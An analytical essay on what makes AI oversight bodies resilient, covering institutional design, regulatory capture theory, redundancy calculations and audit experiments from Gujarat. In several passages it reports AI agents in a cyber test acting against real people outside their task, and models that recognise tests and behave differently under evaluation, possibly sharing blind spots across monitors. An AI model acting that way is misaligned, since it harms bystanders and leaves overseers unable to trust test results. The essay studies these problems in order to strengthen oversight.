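# The resilience of AI oversight institutions: how much depends on their design and how much on the capability gap they face

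## What an AI oversight body is and what it means for one to be resilient

An AI oversight body is a public or private organisation whose job is to test, supervise or restrain AI systems or the companies that build them. Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and the institute claims to be the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. The United States, the European Union, non-profit groups and AI companies run others, which differ greatly in kind.

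The British institute has an American counterpart inside the US Commerce Department. Both test frontier models, the most capable models of the day, and they appear to have tested some of the same ones, including Anthropic's Mythos. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The British institute was still publishing in December 2026, when it released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes how OpenAI's newest models performed against a simulated company network.

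Both bodies sit inside government departments, and, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, neither can regulate anyone. Yet one has kept a part of its work that the other has lost. What keeps such a body doing its job under political pressure, industry influence and fast technical change? And can good design make up for the body knowing less than the companies and systems it oversees?

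### Four kinds of oversight

Public testing institutes run experiments on models, often before release, and report what the models can do. Examples are Britain's AISI and the American Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes work by persuasion. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not want to mandate requirements for developers and offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards.

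The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator in the ordinary sense. It supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, which lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines.

Private auditors examine a model by arrangement with its developer. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, assessed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale on 17 November. During that period SecureBio reported a weakness in the safeguards of one early version, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version. An auditor that cannot compel a developer to act can therefore still change a product, at least when the developer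 is willing to respond to its findings.

Companies also oversee themselves through safety policies, which name levels of dangerous capability and commit the company to certain precautions when a model reaches them. Such a policy is more an arrangement than a body, but it is the most immediate check on many decisions about frontier models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the document in which OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI set the threshold, judged the model against it and chose the safeguards. Self-oversight can lead to real restraint. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, although this put it at a competitive disadvantage. This is the company's own account, and it adds that it makes such decisions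 without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

### Resilience, and the ways of losing it

Institutional resilience is the ability of an oversight body to keep performing its function under stress, and to lose performance gradually instead of all at once. Engineers call this gradual loss graceful degradation. For example, in August 2026 the British institute, AISI, disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The stress in this case was an accident in the institute's own laboratory,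 so the episode doesn't show how it would fare against a minister who wanted to silence it.

This definition differs slightly from the one in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which rates existing oversight arrangements on six criteria from political theory, including resilience. Rost also takes resilience to mean graceful degradation, but judges it by an arrangement's structure, such as whether it has redundancy, diverse institutions and no single point of failure. That is sensible for rating arrangements, but it would be circular when asking whether design produces resilience, because an arrangement with a good structure would count as resilient before anything had tested it. It is safer to treat redundancy as a feature of design and resilience as what the body manages to do when something goes wrong.

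An oversight body has failed if it is abolished, or if it survives but stops doing the work its founders gave it. In 1995 the US Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment by cutting off its funding, but did not repeal the law that created it.

An oversight body can also be captured, meaning that it has come to serve those it oversees, or some other narrow interest, instead of the public. A captured body may still be busy and well funded. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the American centre might soften its findings to please the technology industry, now that its officials have informal instructions to report to a White House office. No one has documented a case of this. The companies' own behaviour is also hard to interpret. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which could be because it values competent testers or because it prefers testers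 without powers to a regulator with them.

Obsolescence means that a body's methods, rules or mandate no longer fit the technology. The British institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, and the institute said the test was solved the first time anyone used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The result showed that the models could do something new, but the test can no longer distinguish a very capable attacker from an even more capable one. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Losing one test in this way does not make a body obsolete, but being unable to replace its tests as fast as models solve them would.

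Rules can also become less effective over time, partly because people respond to them. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that once a law sorts AI systems into risk categories, firms design and label their products to fall into the less regulated ones. He argues that paperwork and audits then multiply while the harm moves elsewhere. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure any actual regime, but it matters for judging resilience because it describes how the visible signs of oversight can increase while its effect declines.

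For that reason, survival and function need separate accounts. An oversight body functions by testing models, telling the public or other officials what it found, and affecting what governments and companies then do. It can do some of these without the others. In mid-2026 the American centre still existed and was still testing models, with what Transformer described as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Yet its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to restrict Mythos, and nobody in the federal government or the companies had a legal duty to heed them.

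Observers can also underrate a body that has stopped publishing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that the centre was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies, and private advice can influence decisions. But outsiders can no longer check, because publication is both part of a testing institute's job and the main evidence that it is still doing the rest.

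### What counts as good design

Design quality is how well a body's arrangements suit its task. It has at least seven parts, and for most bodies readers can learn about each from laws, budgets and published agreements.

| Part of the design | What to look up |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Whether a statute creates the body and lists its duties, or an executive decision that the next executive can undo |
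| Powers | Whether the body can demand information, order changes, delay a release or impose fines |
| Funding | Who sets the budget, for how long, and whether the overseen companies pay any of it |
| Appointments | Who chooses the head, for what term, and on what grounds anyone can dismiss that person |
| Access to models | Whether developers must give access or may refuse, how early it comes and to which versions |
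| Redundancy | Whether a different body could catch the same problem |
| Rules for revision | Who may change the tests and rules, how quickly, and whether anything forces a review |

The judgement should come before any look at how the body fared. Otherwise the survivors will seem well designed because they survived.

Political scientists use the term "insulation" for features that make it hard for politicians to redirect or close a body, such as a statute, fixed terms of office or a board with several members. Most of a body's insulation comes from its legal basis and appointments. In mid-2026 no statute set out the American centre's responsibilities, and in April the White House had removed its new head four days into the job. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law. Transformer favoured this as protection against a hostile administration.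 Because the bill would leave the centre's powers much as they are, it would make the centre harder to close but would not require anyone to heed it.

In both countries, laboratories give access to their models voluntarily. The British institute sees models through agreements with the major laboratories, as The Indian Express notes in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In the United States, a scheme can give officials up to 30 days with a model before launch, and OpenAI put its Astra model through it, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. The government has not published the scheme's terms, so readers cannot check them. It has also declined to give key documents about the scheme to a non-profit group that had sued for them, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

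Having several oversight bodies provides redundancy only if their tests overlap and they have separate routes of access to the model. Two outside bodies, the British institute and SecureBio, examined GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026. The institute's published test covered cyberattacks and SecureBio's covered biology, so neither would have caught what the other missed. Both also needed OpenAI's consent to see the model.

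*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), written for people about to set up new government institutions for AI, proposed a different, earlier scheme with three axes. Purpose is the institution's role: coordinator, analyser, developer or investigator. A coordinator brings together the efforts of others, as the European Data Protection Board does for national data protection agencies. An oversight body, as defined here, is closest to an investigator. Geography covers who belongs to the institution and how far its jurisdiction reaches. Capacity is its infrastructure and its people.

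Stix mapped options and chose not to rank them, so her axes do not measure quality. But geography adds something the table would miss. The British institute tests models made by American companies, and even an Act of Parliament giving it strong powers would reach those companies only so far as they do business in Britain.

She also argues that institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that the ones governments build early will constrain or speed up whatever they try later. That makes the rules for revising them important. But insulating a body can make revision harder. The British institute could rewrite its testing practice within weeks because no statute prescribed it. Fixing a body's methods in law protects it better from a hostile minister but leaves it less room to keep up with the technology, unless the law lets the body revise those methods itself.

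### The capability gap

The capability gap is the distance between overseer and overseen. It has three parts: understanding of the AI system, resources, and speed of change.

Understanding is the hardest of the three to acquire. Rost argues that every kind of oversight presupposes that overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee, a condition he calls cognitive comparability. This condition weakens when a model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves differently in the test. Rost notes that even full access to the model's internal parameters and training records does not solve this problem. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to the system card thezvi quotes. The company has money, staff and unrestricted access, yet it says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The gap in understanding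 therefore exists between a developer and its own model as well as between the state and the developer.

Resources are money, staff and computing power. According to ABC News, the American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer put the British budget at almost six times the American one, because it also counted a loan that brought the American total to about $15 million for the year. More money would let the centre run more tests, but money alone would not let it tell whether a model was behaving differently because it had recognised the test.

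An oversight body can do well on the other two and still fail because it is too slow. The institute that lost five months' work to a five-hour run has skilled staff and early access to models, and it is the richer of the pair. Legislatures move even more slowly than that institute.

Some of these parts overlap with design. Who controls a body's budget and how secure that budget is are matters of design, while the amount of money the body has compared with the companies it oversees is part of the gap. Access rights are part of the design, but they also affect how much the overseer can understand. A single decision, such as a legislature's refusal to fund a body, can both weaken the design and widen the gap. The two possible causes are then confounded, meaning that they vary together in the data and nobody can tell their effects apart. Rost reports this problem in his own sample, where AI companies'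 voluntary commitments have the weakest design and also concern some of the most capable systems.

### Three candidate answers

One simple answer is that an oversight body's design determines how resilient it is. On this view, the body needs a secure legal basis, the power to demand evidence and delay a release, funding that nobody can withdraw on a whim, and rules it can update, but it does not need to know as much as those it oversees. If that is right, well-designed bodies should hold up against both simple and advanced systems, and some AI bodies have a weak record because their founders gave them too few of these things.

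The opposite answer is that the capability gap determines whether an oversight body is resilient. An overseer that cannot evaluate a system has to rely on information from the developer or the system itself, and a legal power to stop something dangerous is of little use to an official who cannot recognise the danger. If so, bodies with very different statutes should run into the same trouble once they face the same models. Good design might delay the failure or make it less abrupt.

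A third answer is that politics decides both a body's design and what becomes of it. Governments that want oversight write strong statutes and then leave the body alone, while governments that do not want it create weak bodies or bypass the ones they inherited. In October 2026 President Trump launched a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy and gave it 120 days to report. Representative Lori Trahan objected that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, as Hindustan Times reported in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A president can create or dissolve such a group at will, and the same is true of much of the machinery around the American centre. If this third answer is correct, then when a study finds that bodies with strong statutes live longer, the cause may be the political support that produced the statutes rather than the statutes themselves.

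## What theory predicts when the overseer knows less than the overseen

The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who knows more about the work and has different interests. A homeowner who hires a builder has this problem, and so does a minister who relies on a testing institute. Principals delegate because they lack the time and skill that watching every step would take, so they look for substitutes, such as paying by results or asking a second expert.

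AI oversight involves several relationships in which the overseer knows less than the overseen. A legislature relies on an oversight body, the body relies partly on what a company shows it, and the company relies on tests of a model it does not fully understand. Theorists disagree about which overseer's ignorance causes the harm, and therefore about how much good institutional design can help.

### Capture and the price of an honest report

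In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler treated the public as the uninformed party. Producers have a lot to gain or lose from a rule that affects their industry, so they inform themselves about it (ProMarket, 2021), while a customer who might lose a few dollars a year does not. Producers can also reward helpful politicians with lobbying, campaign money and later jobs, and a handful of firms can organise this far more easily than millions of customers can. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operated "primarily for its benefit".

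Readers have long associated Stigler's article with the phrase "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used it there. Another ProMarket essay objects that Stigler's "as a rule" is far too strong. The economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), is that even rules that do some good for health or safety can also shelter large firms from competition.

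In Stigler's theory, an industry can capture regulators who understand its products perfectly, so long as voters are not paying attention. If he was right, hiring better engineers would not protect an AI oversight body from capture when the politicians who control it depend on AI companies.

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988; journal version 1991) made the legislature the uninformed party and worked out what an honest regulator costs. In their model, Congress sets the terms for a monopoly and for the agency that investigates it. The firm's technology is either efficient or inefficient, and the firm knows which. Congress sees the firm's final costs but not the reason for them. An efficient firm can therefore pose as an inefficient one, meet the easier cost target with less effort, and keep a fee that Congress meant as compensation for hard work. Economists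 call this gain an informational rent.

The agency's investigation sometimes finds proof of the firm's technology and sometimes finds nothing. The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide proof and claim to have found nothing. If it has proof that the firm is efficient, the firm stands to lose its rent and will reward the agency for hiding the proof. Laffont and Tirole note that cash bribes are uncommon. More often, an official hopes for a job in the industry, has friends there, or likes it when companies refrain from criticising the agency in public. Firms can also work through politicians who have influence over the agency.

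Such favours are wasteful, because they are indirect and carry legal risk. A favour worth one dollar to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, where λ measures the waste. The agency reports honestly only if

(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

Here s₁ is what the agency receives from Congress when it hands over the proof, s₀ is what it receives when it claims to have found nothing, and Φ is the rent the firm keeps if the agency stays silent. The agency's reward for handing over the proof, s₁ − s₀, must be at least Φ divided by what it costs the firm to provide a dollar's worth of favours. If silence is worth $10 million to the firm and each dollar's worth of favours costs it two dollars, the agency must gain at least $5 million by telling the truth.

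The stake depends on how much there is to hide. Let Δβ be the difference in unit cost between the two technologies, e the effort that an inefficient firm needs to meet its target, and ψ(e) the burden of that effort on its managers. An efficient firm meets the same target with effort e − Δβ, so its rent is

Φ = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

When Δβ grows, the last term shrinks and the stake rises. Suppose ψ(e) is e²/2 and e is 4. With Δβ at 1, the stake is 8 − 4.5, or 3.5. With Δβ at 2, it is 8 − 2, or 6, and the reward needed to keep the agency honest rises in the same proportion. A wider information gap therefore means that a firm can afford to spend more on capturing the agency to keep Congress misinformed.

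Institutional design mostly affects the left side of this inequality, and the capability gap mostly affects the right. Protecting officials who deliver bad news raises s₁. Restricting their later jobs in industry raises λ, though Laffont and Tirole warn that such restrictions have significant drawbacks where managers with the right expertise are scarce. A government that punishes unwelcome findings can push s₁ below s₀, which gives the agency a reason to keep quiet even if no company has offered it anything.

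In the model, Congress can also shrink the stake by moving towards a contract that reimburses whatever the firm spends. The firm then gains less from posing as inefficient, but it also has less reason to cut costs. The link between gap and capture therefore holds for a given contract. A Congress that expects capture can offset a wider gap by changing the contract, though this makes the industry less efficient.

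In the model, a firm has no reason to capture an agency that never finds anything, because it keeps its rent anyway. The chance of finding proof depends on the agency's budget for investigation, so more money for testers closes part of the gap but also gives companies more findings worth suppressing. A legislature that increases the budget therefore also needs to protect the people who report the results.

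The model derives its results from assumptions and uses no data. It assumes that Congress serves the public interest, which Laffont and Tirole themselves call an oversimplification. They suggest reading "agency" as a real agency plus the legislative committee that oversees it, and "Congress" as the rest of the legislature. Even then, the model covers only capture of the agency and committee.

Reiss (2014) argues that calling every close relationship between regulator and industry "capture" hides what the public gets out of it. Industry usually has information that no one else has, and it is more willing to share it with a friendly regulator. This argument matters for an institute that sees models only because their developers agree. Good relations narrow the gap in understanding, but they also give the institute more to lose by saying something the developer will dislike. Even if no favour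 changes hands, a tester short of staff may simply pass on a company's own results because producing independent ones is expensive.

### How design might stand in for expertise

An overseer that cannot know enough itself may be able to rely on others to monitor for it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) makes this case about the US Congress and the agencies it supervises, distinguishing "police patrols" from "fire alarms". Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare define a police patrol as central, active and direct oversight, in which legislators read documents, commission scientific studies, visit sites and hold hearings. These activities are costly. With fire alarms, legislators set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor agencies, and respond when somebody complains. Congress may therefore still be in control of the agencies even when it holds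 few hearings.

The same idea can apply one level down, between an oversight body and the companies it oversees. The British institute's model testing is a patrol. Alarms would include legal protection for employees who report dangers, a duty to disclose incidents, or access for outside researchers. None of these requires officials to be able to find the problem themselves.

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two opposing views among scholars. Some believed that expert officials would systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounted to giving it up, while others believed that oversight was sufficient to prevent this. When oversight relies on informants to raise an alarm, much depends on whether legislators can tell real alarms from false ones. An alarm is more believable when the informant would lose a job or reputation for raising it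 falsely, and when the informant has no rival product to sell. Legislators can judge both conditions without knowing any engineering.

Laffont and Tirole give a reason not to expect too much from competing lobbies. In one version of their model, environmentalists want a polluting firm to produce less. The firm wants Congress uninformed so that it can keep its rent, and so do the environmentalists, because an uninformed Congress orders less output. Their pressures on the agency therefore add up instead of cancelling. Groups that would gain from the truth have no influence on the agency, because all it can offer a group is to withhold information. Laffont and Tirole allow that the public could be better off with a stronger group if that group brings in information of its own. So an alarm system needs people with independent evidence, which organised opponents of the industry do not always have.

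Oversight that relies on people raising alarms also needs visible signs of harm. A bank's customers notice missing money, but a model's ability to help someone build a weapon may have no victim until somebody uses it. The people best placed to notice that ability sooner are those who work for the developer. Rost adds that mandatory incident reporting loses its force when the company under scrutiny is the one reporting.

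Another way to reduce the expertise an overseer needs is to shift the burden of proof. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. Under a rule like this, a company can no longer profit by withholding evidence. A company with good evidence will produce it, so officials can treat missing evidence as a bad sign. Officials need to understand clinical trials, but they do not need to understand a drug as well as its maker does, because a useless drug will usually fail a well-run trial however clever its chemists are.

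In Laffont and Tirole's model, a shutdown rule has a similar effect. If Congress closes any firm that cannot match an efficient firm's costs, an efficient firm no longer gains by posing as inefficient, because it would be closed. It therefore gains nothing from the agency's silence, and with only two types of firm, Congress doesn't need the agency. With more types, the agency is useful again for telling apart the firms that stay open. The rule makes sense only if the public can do without what the closed firms would have produced.

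Burden-of-proof rules tend to favour large companies, a problem Stigler would have recognised. Large, established companies can afford to prove a drug safe far more easily than small innovators can, as Conversable Economist reports from Peltzman's work. The many rules of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking law led many smaller banks to leave the market. A leading AI company might therefore welcome a burden-of-proof rule partly because it would burden its rivals. The rule could still be a good one, but the industry would have a reason to help write it.

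The method needs a test that a bad product cannot pass. In the theoretical model, Congress can observe the firm's costs, and a drug trial counts the patients who recover. The equivalent for AI would be a test that a dangerous model fails even if it can recognise the test. Without one, an overseer that insists on proof must either accept weak evidence or refuse every AI model.

### When disclosure stops helping

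Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sets out the full argument for cognitive comparability, the condition that most of these remedies assume. The paper is about a hypothetical AI system with authority over people, but people need the same ability to evaluate a powerful system whether it rules them or they are supposed to inspect it. Rost has since applied the idea to existing oversight arrangements.

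Rost's argument begins with three political philosophers. John Rawls required that citizens be able to follow the reasons for the power exercised over them, and Philip Pettit required that they be able to contest it. Joseph Raz accepted an authority whose reasoning people could not reconstruct, provided they could assess its track record. Rost argues that all three assumed the people judging and the people judged have roughly similar minds, because until now they always have.

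He distinguishes two reasons an outsider may be unable to follow a piece of reasoning. It is opaque when the outsider lacks access or the right tools, which engineers or courts might fix, in some cases through more disclosure. It is incomprehensible when the outsider could see everything and still not follow it, so more disclosure would not help. A judge's 200-page opinion is difficult but comprehensible, since a patient reader can get through it because the judge and the reader think in the same way.

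Rost distinguishes this from the ordinary principal-agent problem by arguing that principal-agent accounts treat missing information as something disclosure could supply, since the principal could in principle understand it. That is a fair description of one part of Laffont and Tirole's model, in which Congress understands the agency's proof as soon as it sees it. It is a less fair description of the rest, because Congress also uses payment by results, the classic answer to an agent who knows more. It writes contracts based on observed costs, which it can do without understanding the technology.

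Rost replies that judging by results requires a measure of success, and someone to decide whether it still captures what people care about. A system far more capable than its overseers could anticipate and shape the measure, and might be the only party able to see that the measure had gone wrong. The argument is persuasive when the result is vague, such as "safe" or "beneficial", but weaker when the result is something like a computer network breach, which outsiders can recognise with little knowledge of the model that caused it.

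In his later paper, Rost specifies more precisely when disclosure restores oversight. It works when a company is merely keeping a comprehensible method secret, and helps only partly when there is too much material for the staff to read. It fails when the system responds to the inspection itself, as a model does when it recognises a test, or when the company under oversight also runs the oversight. Rost therefore draws the line at adaptation rather than raw ability, and predicts that a powerful climate model would remain governable through disclosure while a less capable system that responded strategically would not. The prediction is falsifiable, though nobody has tested it yet. It also narrows his claim, since a large capability gap would matter most when the overseen system can react to being watched.

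Not every failure calls for the same response, and Rost sorts them into three types.

| Type of failure | Why it occurs | Examples | What might cure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent | Current technical limits | Nobody can yet read a model's reasoning reliably, or guarantee that a very capable system accepts correction | Progress in research |
| Design-tractable | The way the arrangement is built | Everything depends on one system; a mandate keeps expanding | Several systems that check each other; limits that an independent reviewer enforces |
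| Theory-requiring | Existing ideas of legitimacy assume comparable minds | Nobody can follow the justification for a decision, or effectively contest it | New political theory |

Rost places institutional resilience in the design-tractable group. This is only weak support for the view that design can compensate for a capability gap, because he judges resilience by structure to begin with. The theory-requiring failures concern whether power is justified. An oversight body could keep catching dangerous models for years while philosophers were still unsure what would make its authority, or the models' influence, legitimate. The contingent failures may matter most to whether a body keeps working, and Rost concedes that the label could understate their seriousness, because the parts of accountability tend to fail together when the gap is large.

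He also concedes that his sorting is disputable. If what looks incomprehensible turns out to be merely opaque, one of the failures he says theory requires becomes contingent, and better research tools could fix it. A sceptic might add that he assumed his conclusion by imagining a system more capable than every human institution. He responds that the same criteria give mixed results for courts, central banks and financial regulators, so not everything fails them. This shows that the criteria can distinguish between ordinary institutions, but not at what level of capability, between a central bank's and a superintelligence's, oversight starts to fail.

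### Does a shutdown order need understanding?

The knowledge gap might not affect some powers at all. Rost argues that correcting a system depends more on authority than on comprehension, since a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system's internal architecture. This is true of carrying out the order, for example by revoking a licence or cutting off a data centre, at least while the system cannot resist.

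The power to shut down AI systems is much less useful to an overseer that can't tell which ones are dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and an overseer has a test that catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It orders 135 shutdowns, 40 of them correct. A second overseer with the same legal power but no test shuts down 135 systems at random, of which about seven are dangerous. Because it would be wrong about 95% of the time, few legislatures would let it keep the power for long.

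Rost comes close to saying this in the earlier of his two papers, where he writes that a formal override is not enough if people cannot use it in practice. His example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, settled the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The arrangement worked while other Romans could watch the dictator, judge him and punish him for overstaying.

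The six-month limit suggests how design can reduce the need for judgement. Power that expires on a set date ends without anyone having to prove that it has become dangerous. A licence for an AI model could lapse in the same way unless the developer produced fresh evidence. A plain event, such as a model reaching a real computer outside its test, could also trigger an order automatically. The British institute's pause in August 2026 followed roughly this kind of event, and the institute did not first need to explain why the agents had behaved as they did.

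Rules like these require overseers to understand events, which is easier than understanding the system. Someone must still notice the event and, when a licence comes up for renewal, decide whether the evidence is good enough. The FDA's approach to AI-based medical devices has the same limit. A manufacturer can agree with the agency in advance which changes it may make to a device, and any other change triggers a new review. Rost considers this the most transferable idea among the arrangements he compared, but expects it to stop working if a system can game the boundaries.

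### What redundancy can and cannot buy

If one overseer is likely to miss things, an obvious remedy is to have several. Suppose three checks each miss 20% of dangerous systems, and their mistakes are independent. A dangerous system gets through only if all three miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of cases, or 0.8%. In this case, the design of the institution makes up for what each overseer doesn't know.

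The weak point is the assumption that checks fail independently, and Rost uses central banks to explain why it might be wrong. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer questions from legislators, who can replace its leaders, so one weak check leaves the others intact. But every check relies on somebody outside the bank being able to evaluate its performance, and if nobody could, all of them would weaken at once. Checks on AI may share a similar dependence, for instance if every tester uses methods that a model can recognise.

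Let b be the share of dangerous systems that fall into a blind spot common to all the checks. Outside it, each of n checks misses a share m, independently of the others. The share that gets through is

b + (1 − b) × mⁿ

With three checks, m at 20% and b at 10%, the result is 10.7%, more than thirteen times the figure for independent checks. Nearly all of the misses come from the blind spot. Halving each check's own error, from 20% to 10%, lowers the result only to 10.1%, while halving the blind spot lowers it to 5.8%.

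For an arrangement with fewer checks the priorities change. The same formula, with the same starting values, gives these shares of dangerous systems missed:

| Checks in place | Missed now | After adding one more check | After halving the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28.0% | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| Two | 13.6% | 10.7% | 8.8% |
| Three | 10.7% | 10.1% | 5.8% |

An oversight system with one check benefits more from adding a second than from addressing blind spots. Once it has two, a better understanding of what both miss is more useful than a third check. Whether design or the capability gap matters more therefore depends on how many checks a body already has. The point at which the priority changes depends on the values assumed, and no theory supplies the real ones.

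Testers may share a blind spot because of the capability gap, if a model can deceive all of them, and only better science would fix that. They may also share one because they all depend on the same company for access, which a legislature could change. GPT-6.2 Astra had about one published outside check for each danger, the British institute's for cyberattacks and SecureBio's for biology. On these figures, a second tester for each danger would be the better investment, provided it had its own route of access.

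## Experiments that changed the rules of inspection or the strength of the inspector

Laffont and Tirole's model predicts that an inspector will report honestly when doing so pays better than staying silent. Researchers have tested a similar prediction at factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India. At about the same time, they tested the effect of simply increasing the number of inspections a regulator carries out.

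### Auditors who no longer worked for the factory

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the original rule, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's air and wastewater, and sent the results to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

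The rule had safeguards. Audit teams needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors whose reports were inaccurate. A plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

Even so, plants could shop around for a favourable report. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably never took all the measurements. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

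For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different rule in a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new rule and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new rule, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then re-checked a random fifth of the readings, arriving unannounced to measure the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter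 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To find out how honest audits were under the old rule, the colleges also re-checked some of those plants near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit. The colleges found that 59% were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

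Across all pollutants, audits overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points under the old rule and by about five points under the new one, a reduction of roughly 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both rules at the same time, 15 of them in the second year, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rule. So the new rule did not simply attract better auditors, since each firm had the same expertise at both sets of plants. These auditors already knew how to measure pollution but had little reason to do it under the old rule.

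The trial does not show how much each part of the reform contributed, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts as a package. They argue that the parts depended on each other. An auditor whom nobody re-checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings, and re-checks do little if a reputation for leniency still wins customers. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. At plants under the new rule, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) But the bonus began everywhere at once, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

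More honest reports also led to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rule. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rule accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

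The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, though often not to the legal limit, and the others changed little. This fits the way the board punished violations. Closure warnings and power cuts made up over 70% of its actions for readings more than ten times the limit, but under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

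So honest auditing mattered most where the regulator was likely to act on the auditors' reports. An AI testing institute without regulatory power might report as truthfully as Gujarat's reformed auditors and still give developers much less reason to change a model.

The reform appears to have been worth the money. Duflo and colleagues put its cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. They followed the plants for only two years, and the colleges that re-checked the audits might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

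Pollution is also unusually easy to check. If an auditor in Gujarat reported a false reading, a second visitor could get the true one by having a water sample tested in a laboratory. But a second test of a language model may miss the same problems as the first.

### More inspections, chosen by lot

The board also had its own inspectors, but too few to visit every plant as often as the rules required. In a second experiment, run at the same time, the same researchers gave the board the resources to inspect more. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, 481 of the 960 highly polluting plants in the sample received extra inspections. Each of these plants was to have one guaranteed inspection a year and a 66% chance of another in each of the remaining three quarters, or about three a year on average.

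*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that inspections more than doubled but compliance rose only slightly. The paper attributes this to the extra visits going to the wrong plants. The experiment required the board to allocate these visits at random, and they found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When the board used its own judgement, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year.

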